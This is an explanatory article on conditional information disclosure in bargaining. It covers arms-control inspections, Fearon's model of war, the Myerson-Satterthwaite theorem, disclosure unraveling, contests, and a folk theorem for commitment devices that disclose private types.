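# Conditional disclosure: sharing secrets only if the other side reciprocates, and whether this prevents exploitation in bargaining

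## Why do bargainers keep secrets that would help them agree?

In conditional disclosure, one bargainer reveals a secret only if the other meets a stated condition, such as revealing a secret in return. Economists, political scientists and cryptographers have each studied parts of the subject, because negotiations often break down when one side lacks a fact that another already knows.

Suppose a small manufacturer wants to sell itself to a larger rival. The owner knows how strong the firm's orders are and that the whole business depends on one supplier. The rival knows how much it would save by merging the two plants. A sale would leave both better off, but neither can judge a price without the other's information. If the owner opened the books, the rival could break off the talks and copy the production process without paying for it, or buy the supplier's entire output and leave the smaller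 firm without parts.

### Taking the secret and using it as a weapon

Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. An enforceable property right over the use of the information would solve this problem. Arrow thought the law could provide such a right only in part, because any productive use of information reveals some of it and employees take what they know from firm to firm. A buyer who cannot see the information first may base his offer on the average value of similar information in the past, and so offer too little for the best secrets.

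Arrow's paradox may be less severe than he suggested. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, argues that a buyer can often judge beforehand whether information would be relevant to him. His doubt then shifts to whether the seller can obtain the information and will pass it on faithfully. Proof of the seller's competence would help with that doubt, but it would not stop a buyer from keeping what he has seen.

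A secret that the other side can use against its owner is more serious, because sharing it may leave the owner worse off than if the talks had never begun. The best-documented cases come from arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an agreement to limit weapons must let each side see enough to catch cheating. The inspections that prove compliance can also help the inspecting side attack the inspected base or judge forces that the agreement does not cover. If an inspection that would catch cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would save money by arming less.

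Iraq after the Gulf War is one of their cases. On their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or its vulnerability to a coup, since either would be a reason to turn inspectors away, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it had no other assurance that Germany was staying weak. American officials saw the same problem. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* quotes Secretary of State George Shultz in 1988 on the need to balance the intrusiveness of the inspections that Washington demanded of the Soviet Union against their effect on America's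 own security.

### Games with private information

Game theorists model such situations as games with private information, or Bayesian games. Each player has a *type*, which is everything the player privately knows that affects the payoffs. The game starts with a random draw of the players' types from a probability distribution that all the players know, called the *common prior*. Each player then sees only its own type. A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might have. The strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if no player of any type can expect to do better by switching to another action, given the prior and the other players' strategies.

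*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) is mainly about bargaining between computer agents, but it illustrates these ideas with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 either accepts it or fights. Country 2's army is weak or strong, and it has a weak point at one of two sites. Country 1 knows neither the army's strength nor the weak point's location. It thinks the two sites equally likely, and it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it does not risk a sneak attack. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also learn the location, and country 1 would then gain by attacking.

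Letting inspectors in is a form of *verifiable disclosure*, which can be incomplete but not false. Formally, a player announces a set of types that must contain its true type. The set can range from every possible type, which reveals nothing, to the true type alone. In the example, country 2 cannot announce "strong, at one site or the other", which would prove its strength without revealing its weak point.

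An outcome is *ex post efficient* if, once all the types are known, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. War over a divisible territory is not ex post efficient, because both sides suffer losses from fighting and could have agreed on the same division without it. An outcome is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by pretending to be another. When nobody can check what the players claim about themselves, any plan must be incentive compatible to work, because weak players will pretend to be strong if strength is rewarded.

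### Why states do not simply show their strength

The political scientist James Fearon built his account of war on the same difficulty. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), two parties have $100 to divide, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both prefer any split that leaves each with more than that. More generally, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes gambling, both are better off with any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than with war. Because fighting always costs something, this bargaining range always exists, provided the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

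Private information can hide the range of splits that both sides would prefer to fighting. If each side is sure it would win, each values the fight at $80 and will not take less, so no split of $100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same evidence would not hold such incompatible beliefs, so the disagreement must come from facts that only one side knows. But the parties could then pool what they know, agree on the odds and settle, so we still need to explain why they do not.

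Bargainers keep secrets partly because the other side may dismiss what they reveal as a bluff. If A demanded less whenever B said it was ready to fight, B would say so whether or not it was ready. A would therefore learn nothing from the statement and would do best to ignore it. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that some bluster from St. Petersburg was to be expected. A state can make its words more credible by doing something an irresolute state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such actions are informative largely because they risk war.

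Bargainers may also keep a secret because revealing it would weaken them if talks failed. In early 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Fearon notes that most historians think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

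Fearon proves the claim about mere announcements in a formal model, but he writes only that concealment's role seems plausible and that nobody had yet worked out the theory. The weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example is one way to model that role. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

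### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no negotiating rules can solve the problem for a wide class of ordinary sales. A seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to himself and regards the other's value as an independent draw from a known range, in which every value has some chance of occurring. Both are risk-neutral and value money and the object separately. Either can refuse to take part if, knowing his own value, he expects to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money. If the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then.

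The proof covers every procedure by using the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any form of haggling, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then play their haggling strategies for them. The result would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie to the mediator, so it is enough to study procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

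Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and a sale takes place whenever the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with a value of $61 can always report $60. He would then get the object as often as a $60 buyer does, on the same terms, and gain a dollar more each time he got it. To give him no reason to underreport, his expected gain has to grow with his value at a rate equal to his chance of getting the object. Averaged over all values, the buyer must therefore gain about $16.67, and by symmetry so must the seller. Together they must gain about $33.33, but trade produces an average gain of only about $16.67, counting the occasions when there is no sale. An outside party would have to supply the other $16.67, which agrees with Myerson and Satterthwaite's figure of one sixth of the range.

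Without the subsidy, no procedure can do better in this case than to produce a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple game reaches that limit. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $30 asks $45 and a buyer with a value of $50 bids about $41.67, so they don't trade, although any price between $30 and $50 would have suited both. Across all possible pairs, about 44% of the worthwhile sales fail. These are the sales with the least to gain, so roughly 16% of the possible gains are lost.

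The result has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with only two possible values on each side. The seller's is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects what they will pay strongly enough. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

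The assumption that matters most for disclosure is that the mediator has to take each side's word. All of the $33.33 in the example goes to paying people not to lie. If each side can prove its value, nobody has to pay for honesty, which is why *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) can drop incentive compatibility from its requirements. But a buyer who proves that he would pay $90 invites the seller to ask $89. In some settings silence looks so suspicious that almost everyone discloses anyway, which economists call unraveling, but the same paper gives examples in which the ability to disclose unconditionally does not lead to an efficient outcome.

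### The parts of a conditional disclosure protocol

A conditional disclosure protocol specifies what a party releases, on what condition, and what makes the condition binding.

A party can release its whole type, meaning all of its private information, or only part of it. The manufacturer might show its order book and leave out the supplier's name. Sometimes the parts can't be separated, as with the inspectors who see the army and the weak point on the same visit. Coe and Vaynman explain the most successful arms agreement of the interwar years by its narrow scope. It limited only the building of capital ships, which each side could count through espionage, without admitting inspectors.

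A bargainer can make disclosure conditional on what the other side discloses, the terms it offers or how it later behaves. For example, a manufacturer might release its figures only if a rival releases its estimate of the savings from a merger. This prevents the rival from taking the figures and giving nothing in return, but both firms can still use what they have learned.

Under a condition on terms, a party discloses its secret only after the other side has accepted a price or a pricing formula. In the sale just described, the buyer and seller could first commit to trade at the midpoint of their true values whenever the buyer's is higher, and then prove those values. A seller with a value of $30 and a buyer with a value of $50 would trade at $40, and every other pair that could gain from trading would also get a price. Without the prior commitment, a buyer who proved his value was $50 might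 face a demand for $49.

A condition on conduct restricts what the other side does after learning a secret. For example, a rival agrees not to approach a supplier, or one country agrees not to attack another's weak point. On Coe and Vaynman's reading, Iraq objected to the inspectors because it feared what the United States would do with their findings, so an exchange of secrets would not have met its objection.

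The binding part may be a contract that a court enforces, a third party who holds both secrets until the conditions are met, or a commitment device, which is a rule each side submits in advance that fixes what it will do and disclose in response to the other side's rule. Conditions on disclosure and on terms can be checked before or when the secret is released, but a promise about conduct has to hold afterward, when the discloser can no longer take the secret back. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, and the prospect of meeting again does not help because a dead man cannot retaliate. A party whose secret would let the other side destroy it has the same problem, so it needs an enforcer that would survive that party's defeat.

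## Is the ability to disclose voluntarily not enough?

Bargainers would not need conditional protocols if the suspicion raised by silence always made them reveal their secrets, a process called unraveling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how unraveling works for sellers who can prove the quality of their product.

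### How silence gives a secret away

Suppose several buyers compete for the small manufacturer, so the owner receives whatever they expect the firm to be worth. The firm is worth $3 million, $6 million or $9 million, and the buyers think the three values equally likely. Only the owner knows the true value, but the buyers know the owner has audited accounts that would prove it at no cost.

If no owner showed the accounts, buyers would pay the average value, $6 million. The owner of a $9 million firm would gain $3 million by showing them, so that owner does. Buyers then know that a silent owner's firm is worth either $3 million or $6 million, and they pay $4.5 million. At that price, the owner of a $6 million firm also gains by disclosing. Only owners of $3 million firms are left, and they receive $3 million whether or not they disclose. Buyers can work through these steps in advance, so they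 treat silence as proof that a firm is worth only $3 million.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, separate two claims in this argument. The weaker claim is that complete disclosure is an equilibrium, because buyers who assume the worst about a silent owner make silence unprofitable. The stronger claim is that it is the only equilibrium. This holds if, in any group of types that stay silent together, at least one would strictly gain by disclosing, as the owner of the $9 million firm does. In many bargaining problems, only the weaker claim holds.

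### Costs and doubts

Disclosure may cost money. If the audit costs $2 million, the owner of a $9 million firm still pays for it and nets $7 million. Buyers then offer silent owners $4.5 million. The owner of a $6 million firm would net only $4 million by disclosing, so stays silent, and unraveling stops after one step. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) introduced models of this kind. The harm a competitor could do with the disclosed information can deter disclosure in the same way.

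A cost does not always stop unraveling. If the audit costs $1 million, the owner of the $6 million firm nets $5 million by disclosing and does so. If it costs $2 million, there is an equilibrium in which that owner stays silent, but also one in which he discloses. Buyers might assume that any silent owner has a $3 million firm and offer only that much, so he does better to disclose and net $4 million. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows in a general model that complete disclosure can be an equilibrium even when disclosure is costly, but that under mild conditions there is also an equilibrium in which some owners withhold what they know.

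Buyers may also doubt whether the owner has anything to disclose, a possibility that Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied. Suppose the audit is free again, but half of all owners, whatever their firm is worth, have no accounts and cannot prove that they have none. Owners who can prove a value of $6 million or $9 million still do so. An owner who could prove a value of $3 million stays silent and passes for someone without accounts. Buyers pay $5.25 million for any silent owner's firm, so this owner gains $2.25 million by staying silent. Ali and colleagues also mention that some people draw no conclusion from silence. Such buyers would still pay $6 million.

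Bertomeu and colleagues treat cost and doubt as a single friction, a disclosure cost that only the informed party knows. In their model, an owner without accounts has an infinite cost. They fitted the model to managers' forecasts of company earnings and estimated costs that were high on average and varied widely across firms. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which is hard to explain if every firm faces the same known cost and discloses only when its news is good enough to outweigh that cost.

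### When the others can assume the worst

Unraveling also depends on what each party wants the others to believe. In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) identify when full disclosure can be an equilibrium in games where players can prove facts about themselves before they act. They say that one type *wants to masquerade* as another if it would do better when everyone believed it was the other type and acted on that belief. We can draw an arrow from each type to every type it wants to masquerade as. For the manufacturer, all the arrows run from less valuable firms to more valuable ones.

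A *worst-case type* in a group is one that no other member of the group wants to pass for. If a player says something vague, or nothing, the others can assume the player is the worst-case type among those that could have made the same statement, so nobody gains by being vague. When the arrows never form a loop, every group has a worst-case type. Complete disclosure is then an equilibrium, provided each type has suitable evidence, and proof of a player's exact type is always suitable. The players may still settle on a different equilibrium in which they reveal less.

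### The army and its weak point

The arrows do form a loop in the example of the two countries on the verge of war, where inspectors cannot measure country 2's army without also learning which of two sites is its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the example from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, whose model has an army of unknown strength but no weak point. Slantchev and Tarar defend the idea that wars begin when both sides expect to do well by fighting. In their model, war breaks out exactly when the uninformed country is confident enough that its opponent is weak, but the opponent is actually strong.

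For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each country would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, so it expects 0.2 or 0.6 from fighting. Country 1 thinks the two are equally likely. It could offer country 2 a share of 0.6, which either type would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which only a weak opponent would accept. Country 1 would then have an equal chance of keeping 0.8 and of fighting a strong opponent, from which it expects 0.2. That averages 0.5, so country 1 makes the low offer. If country 2 is strong, it refuses, and the war destroys 0.2 that the two could have shared.

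Country 1 could always secure peace with the higher offer, but only by overpaying a weak opponent. The low offer is better for it as long as the probability of a strong army is below

(*p*S − *p*W) / (*p*S − *p*W + *c*1 + *c*2),

where *p*S and *p*W are country 2's chances of winning when strong and when weak, and *c*1 and *c*2 are the two countries' costs of war. Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%.

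Country 1 can also launch a sneak attack, whether or not there is a war. Suppose an attack on the right site raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.3, while an attack on the wrong site lowers country 1's payoff by 0.2 and leaves country 2's unchanged. If each site is equally likely to be the right one, an attack would lower country 1's payoff by 0.05 on average, so it doesn't attack. It would attack only if it were more than two-thirds sure of the site.

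A strong country 2 could let the inspectors in. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, which country 2 would accept, and attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.3. Country 2 gets 0.6 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, so it keeps them out. Letting them in would prevent the war but leave the two countries no better off in total, because country 2 would lose 0.2 more from the attack than country 1 would gain.

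| If country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, offer of 0.2, war | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Inspection, offer of 0.6, sneak attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Inspection with no weak point to find, offer of 0.6, peace | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The manufacturer's buyers could punish silence by assuming the worst. Country 1 has no equivalent assumption, because a country with its weak point at the first site wants to be mistaken for one with its weak point at the second, and vice versa. Whatever country 1 concludes from a refusal, it can attack only one site, so a country whose weak point is at the other site does better by refusing. Complete disclosure therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Country 2 would lose its reason for refusing if country 1 could make a binding promise not to attack, or if country 2 could prove its army's strength without revealing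 its weak point.

A firm with a secret technology can be in the same position. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives conditions under which players who can certify their information reveal all of it, and examples in which they do not. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe its seventh example, in which a firm will not disclose a technology that gives it an edge over its competitor. The firm's other private information also stays hidden, and the outcome is inefficient.

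Jansen (2011) analyses a similar choice for two firms that compete by deciding how much to produce, where each can freely copy any technology it sees. A firm that reveals an efficient technology may persuade its rival to produce less, but it also lets the rival use that technology. Jansen finds that at most one firm shares anything in equilibrium. If the two firms' technologies come from similar distributions, there is an equilibrium in which neither shares. One firm may share when efficient technologies are much more likely than inefficient ones, and in some of these equilibria it reveals only its best technologies or only its intermediate ones.

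### Who makes the offer

If there were no weak point to discover, inspectors would learn only how strong the army is. A strong country 2 could safely admit them, and country 1 would then offer it 0.6. Country 1 would take a refusal as proof of weakness and offer 0.2, which a weak country 2 would accept. This unraveling would prevent the war, so country 1 would get 0.6 on average instead of 0.5, while country 2's average would stay at 0.4.

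DiGiovanni and Clifton write that a strong country prefers to disclose in this version of the game. But if country 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Slantchev and Tarar's model, a strong country 2 gets 0.6 whether it discloses or fights, so it is indifferent between the two. There is therefore an equilibrium in which it stays silent and fights, as well as a peaceful one. An offer of 0.61 would give country 2 a reason to disclose and still leave country 1 much better off than war would. But once country 1 has seen the army, it has no reason to offer more than 0.6.

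Ali and colleagues show that this difficulty is common when the party that receives the information also makes the offer. Suppose an object is worth nothing to the seller, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If the seller learns nothing, the best price to ask is $50, and half of all buyers don't buy. If a buyer proves their exact value, the seller charges that amount and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer with the highest value in a silent group therefore never does strictly better by disclosing, so the usual reason to break the silence is missing.

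Vaguer statements can help both sides. Suppose buyers prove only whether their value is above $50, between $25 and $50, between $12.50 and $25, and so on. The seller's best price for each group is the lowest value in it, so every buyer gets the object. The average buyer's gain rises from $12.50 to about $16.67, and the seller's from $25 to about $33.33. No buyer gains by saying anything else if the seller responds to an unexpected statement by assuming the highest value consistent with it.

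The same suspicion also supports an equilibrium in which every buyer says nothing and the price stays at $50. Ali and colleagues prove that in such settings, for any way of informing the seller that someone could design in advance, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium in which both sides earn almost exactly what they would under that design. The possible outcomes range from complete silence to trade with every buyer, so voluntary disclosure allows efficient trade but doesn't guarantee it. In this pricing problem, only the efficient outcomes remain if we also assume that people tend to tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by withholding it.

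### The village on the mountain

A party that can prove as much or as little as it likes may also disclose only part of its information. DiGiovanni and Clifton show this with a game inspired by Giorgio Martini's *Multidimensional Disclosure* (2018). A mountain covers a square with sides of length 1, and a village runs along its left and bottom edges. The village's warriors camp somewhere on the square, and their strength equals their distance from the nearer of the two edges. An attacker proposes a split of some disputed territory. If the village refuses, the attacker drops paratroopers on the mountain. The attacker wants them to land close to the camp, while the village wants them to land as far from its houses as possible. The village can prove any true statement about the camp's position for free.

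If the two sides fight, the village's payoff is the distance from its houses to the landing site, plus its warriors' strength, minus a cost of 0.1. Suppose the camp is 0.3 from the left edge and 0.7 from the bottom edge, so the warriors' strength is 0.3. If the village proves this, the paratroopers will land on the camp in a fight, and the village's payoff from fighting will be 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The attacker therefore offers 0.5, and the village accepts.

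If the village keeps quiet, the attacker has to aim at the average position of all the camps whose villages keep quiet. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, that point is about 0.38 from each edge. Fighting is then worth about 0.58 to the village, so it stays silent and fights, and the attacker gets about 0.19. A peaceful split that gave the village the same 0.58 would leave the attacker with 0.42. The attacker cannot take the village's word for its strength and offer that split, because weaker villages would overstate their strength.

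In this equilibrium, villages whose warriors' strength is above about 0.38 disclose and the rest stay silent. The exact cutoff depends on how much territory the attacker demands from a silent village, but the reason unraveling stops does not. When the manufacturer's buyers average the values of silent firms, the result is always lower than the best of those values, so the owner of the best firm discloses. By contrast, the camps of the silent villages fill an L-shaped strip along the two edges, and the average of positions in an L can lie well away from both edges. For instance, a camp 0.1 from the left edge and 0.9 from the bottom has a strength of 0.1, as does a camp with these distances reversed, but the point halfway between them is 0.5 from each edge. In the equilibrium, the average position of the silent camps is as far from the houses as the strongest of those camps, so no silent village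 gains by disclosing.

Complete disclosure is an equilibrium of this game too. Villages would only like to pass for stronger ones, never weaker ones, so the arrows cannot form a loop. If the attacker responded to every vague statement by assuming the weakest camp consistent with it, every village would have a reason to disclose. The village game therefore allows complete disclosure but does not rule out partial silence, whereas the weak-point game has no equilibrium with complete disclosure.

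### Contests in which disclosure never pays

Firms that race for a patent or compete for a public contract spend money whether they win or lose. Economists often model such a contest as an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays. In *Information Sharing in Contests*, Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015) ask whether two such firms would tell each other what winning is worth to them. Each firm can either prove its exact value or reveal nothing, so the analysis does not cover vaguer statements like the buyers' price ranges.

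Suppose each firm's value *s* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither discloses, it is an equilibrium for each firm to bid *s*²/2. If the rival does so, a firm with value *s* that bids as if its value were *z* wins with probability *z* and pays *z*²/2. Its expected gain, *sz* − *z*²/2, is largest when *z* equals *s*, which gives *s*²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and gains 0.32 on average. Together, the two firms spend an average of 1/3 on a prize that is worth an average of 2/3 to the firm that values it more.

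Suppose the firm with a value of 0.8 proves its value while its rival stays silent. A rival with a low value gives up, but a rival with a higher one knows how much it has to beat. By Kovenock and colleagues' formulas, disclosing lowers the firm's expected gain from 0.32 to about 0.23. Silence is better for every value above the minimum. It is also better when the rival discloses, because a firm that knows its rival's value and conceals its own has the advantage. So if firms must choose a disclosure policy before they learn their values, silence is the better choice whatever the other firm does.

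If the firms choose after learning their values, mutual silence is still an equilibrium, and so is complete disclosure. But complete disclosure requires each firm to hold the strange belief that a silent rival's value for the prize exactly equals its own, and to bid aggressively as a result. Even then, every firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

If the firms agree that each will disclose only if the other does, and agree on nothing else, their expected profits don't change. Once both values are known, the firm with the higher value can expect to gain the difference between the two values, and the other firm can expect to gain nothing. Averaged over the rival's possible values, a firm's expected profit is again *s*²/2. The firms spend less in total, but the firm that values the prize less sometimes wins it, and these two effects on profit cancel exactly.

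DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a much better outcome, in which the firm with the higher value bids a tiny amount and the other bids nothing. A firm with value *s* would then gain almost *s*² on average, about twice what it gets from the contest. The firms would have to bind themselves to these low bids and prove their values, since otherwise each would claim the higher one. They could get part of this improvement without revealing anything, by agreeing to bid nothing and letting a coin flip decide the winner. Their combined gain would then average 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the contest and nearly 2/3 in DiGiovanni and Clifton's arrangement. So half of the improvement requires only a binding agreement to bid low. The firms need disclosure only for the other half, which comes from giving the prize to the firm that values it more.

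These figures include only the firms' own gains. If their spending also benefits other people, as research often does, an agreement that reduces it can leave society worse off. Kovenock and colleagues find that, in that case, a ban on mutual disclosure would help outsiders without hurting the firms.

Mutual disclosure hurts both firms when the prize is worth the same to each and each has only part of the information about its value. For example, two firms might compete for a new market after surveying different groups of customers. If they pool their surveys, both know exactly what the market is worth and bid so hard for it that neither expects any profit, whereas each expects to gain something if the surveys stay secret. Neither firm would therefore sign an agreement that required both to disclose but left them free to bid as they liked.

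## What becomes possible when disclosure depends on the other side's commitment?

Two firms in a contest gain nothing from exchanging secrets unless they also commit to bidding low. A country with a weak point cannot safely admit inspectors unless its rival has committed not to attack. In both cases, the holder of a secret wants to disclose it only to someone who has already committed not to use it harmfully. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with a *commitment game*, in which each player's rule for disclosing and acting can depend on the other players' rules.

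### Commitments that respond to commitments

Earlier work on such rules dealt with games without secrets. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple. Each spouse does better by being aggressive than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate than fight. Each hires a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's style. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive too.

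The lawyers are commitment devices. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many strategies and no private information, there is a set of devices whose equilibria produce every feasible payoff above a certain floor. A player's floor is the most it can secure when the other is trying to hold its payoff down. Economists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*. The devices are voluntary, so a player can decline to commit, and the other player's device then cannot respond to the specific action that player chooses.

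A player's choice of device can also reveal private information. Kalai and colleagues show this with a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Two players live at different places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They cannot talk, and they can dig it up only if both go to the right place. Without devices, they succeed at most two-thirds of the time. With devices, they can always succeed. Each player submits a "stubborn" device if the treasure is at home and a "flexible" one otherwise. A stubborn device sends its player home. A flexible device sends its player to the other's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible.

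This works because the treasure hunters want the same thing. A bargainer, by contrast, would submit whichever device suggested the most profitable type, and the other side would stop believing the signal. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) showed that if players choose their devices after learning their own types, they can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible, incentive compatible and *interim individually rational*. This last condition extends the floor to games with secrets. Because the outcome must be incentive compatible, these devices cannot get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

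### Adding disclosure to the device

DiGiovanni and Clifton add a *disclosure function* to each device. Each player first learns its own randomly drawn type, then all players submit devices simultaneously. The disclosure function determines which other players learn the player's type, and the *response function* selects the player's action in the original bargaining game. Both functions can depend on which devices the others submitted. The response function can also use any types the other devices disclosed and a random signal that everyone sees.

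For instance, the owner of the small manufacturer might submit a device that shows the company's books to a buyer only if the buyer's device contains an acceptable pricing formula and a commitment to leave the supplier alone. In the model, a device discloses either a player's whole type or none of it, because the theorem doesn't require partial disclosure. With three or more players, a device can disclose the type to some of the other players but not others.

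### The two conditions on payoffs

The theorem uses two conditions, which are easiest to write for two players. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be their types, and let a *policy* *μ* assign a pair of actions, or a lottery over such pairs, to every combination of types. A payoff *x* is *feasible* if some policy produces it, so that for every type of player 1

*x*₁(*t*₁) = E[ *u*₁(*t*₁, *t*₂, *μ*(*t*₁, *t*₂)) | *t*₁ ],

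and similarly for player 2. Here *u*₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game, and E[… | *t*₁] is the average over player 2's possible types, given what player 1 knows. The policy can make use of both types, even though neither player starts out knowing both.

A payoff is interim individually rational if player 2 has a punishment *τ*₂, depending only on player 2's own type, such that for every type of player 1

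*x*₁(*t*₁) ≥ max over *a*₁ of E[ *u*₁(*t*₁, *t*₂, *a*₁, *τ*₂(*t*₂)) | *t*₁ ],

and player 1 has a punishment that does the same to player 2. The right-hand side is the most that player 1 can expect from any action *a*₁ when player 2 is punishing it and player 1 does not know player 2's type.

We can calculate these floors for the two countries on the verge of war. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks the two are equally likely, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2's harshest punishment is to refuse every offer and fight. Country 1 would then get 0.2 against a strong army and 0.6 against a weak one, so its floor is 0.4. Country 1's harshest punishment is to offer country 2 nothing and strike one of the two possible weak points at random. A hit lowers country 2's payoff by 0.3, so a random strike lowers it by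 0.15 on average. Country 2's floor is therefore 0.45 if its army is strong and 0.05 if it is weak. The random strike would also lower country 1's payoff by 0.05 on average, but a binding device carries out the punishment anyway.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem states that a payoff can arise in an equilibrium of the commitment game if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. Forges also required the payoff to be incentive compatible, but this theorem does not.

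### The proof

For any policy *μ* whose payoffs meet both conditions, each player submits a device written for that policy. A player submits the same device whatever their type, so the submission reveals nothing about it. If the other player has submitted the matching device, the device discloses its owner's type and plays its part of *μ*. Otherwise it discloses nothing and carries out the punishment.

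The devices must be able to follow these instructions with the information they have. When they match, each releases its owner's type, so both players know both types and can play *μ*. If *μ* specifies a lottery, the shared random signal determines which actions they take. When the devices don't match, the punishment depends only on the punisher's own type, which the punisher already knows.

Now suppose player 1 submits a different device. Player 2's device then withholds *t*₂ and plays *τ*₂. Whether or not player 1's new device discloses *t*₁, it must choose an action against *τ*₂ without access to *t*₂. By the second condition, no action gives player 1 more than *x*₁(*t*₁), the payoff from submitting the matching device. The same argument applies to player 2, so neither player gains by switching, and the devices form an equilibrium.

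When one of three or more players deviates, those whose devices match disclose their types to one another so that they can coordinate the punishment, and hide their types only from the deviator. A Nash equilibrium has to withstand deviations by only one player, so it does not matter how the devices respond if two players deviate at once.

By the same theorem, the devices can support only payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Any equilibrium payoff is feasible because whatever the devices do amounts to a policy. It must also be interim individually rational because player 1 can decline to commit. Player 2's device can respond to the refusal, but not to player 1's type, which stays hidden, or to the action player 1 plans to take. Its response is therefore a fixed policy that depends only on *t*₂, and player 1 can choose the best action against it. If the equilibrium gave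 some type of player 1 less than that action would, that type would have declined to commit.

Incentive compatibility is no longer a constraint. Players have as much reason as before to pass for another type, but no device lets them do so. The matching device discloses their true type, and every other device triggers the punishment.

### Why the punisher must stay hidden

In the second condition, the maximum is taken outside the average because a deviator has to choose a single action without knowing the punisher's type. A deviator who learned the type first could choose the best action against each type, and the maximum would move inside the average. The deviator's payoff would then be at least as high, so the threat of punishment would no longer be enough to support some outcomes.

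In the example, country 1 expects 0.4 from war when it does not know where country 2's weak point is. If it learned the location, it would also strike the weak point and gain another 0.1, so it would expect 0.5 from war. Country 2 could then no longer hold country 1 to a deal worth less than 0.5, and country 2 would lose 0.3 from the strike whenever it carried out its threat.

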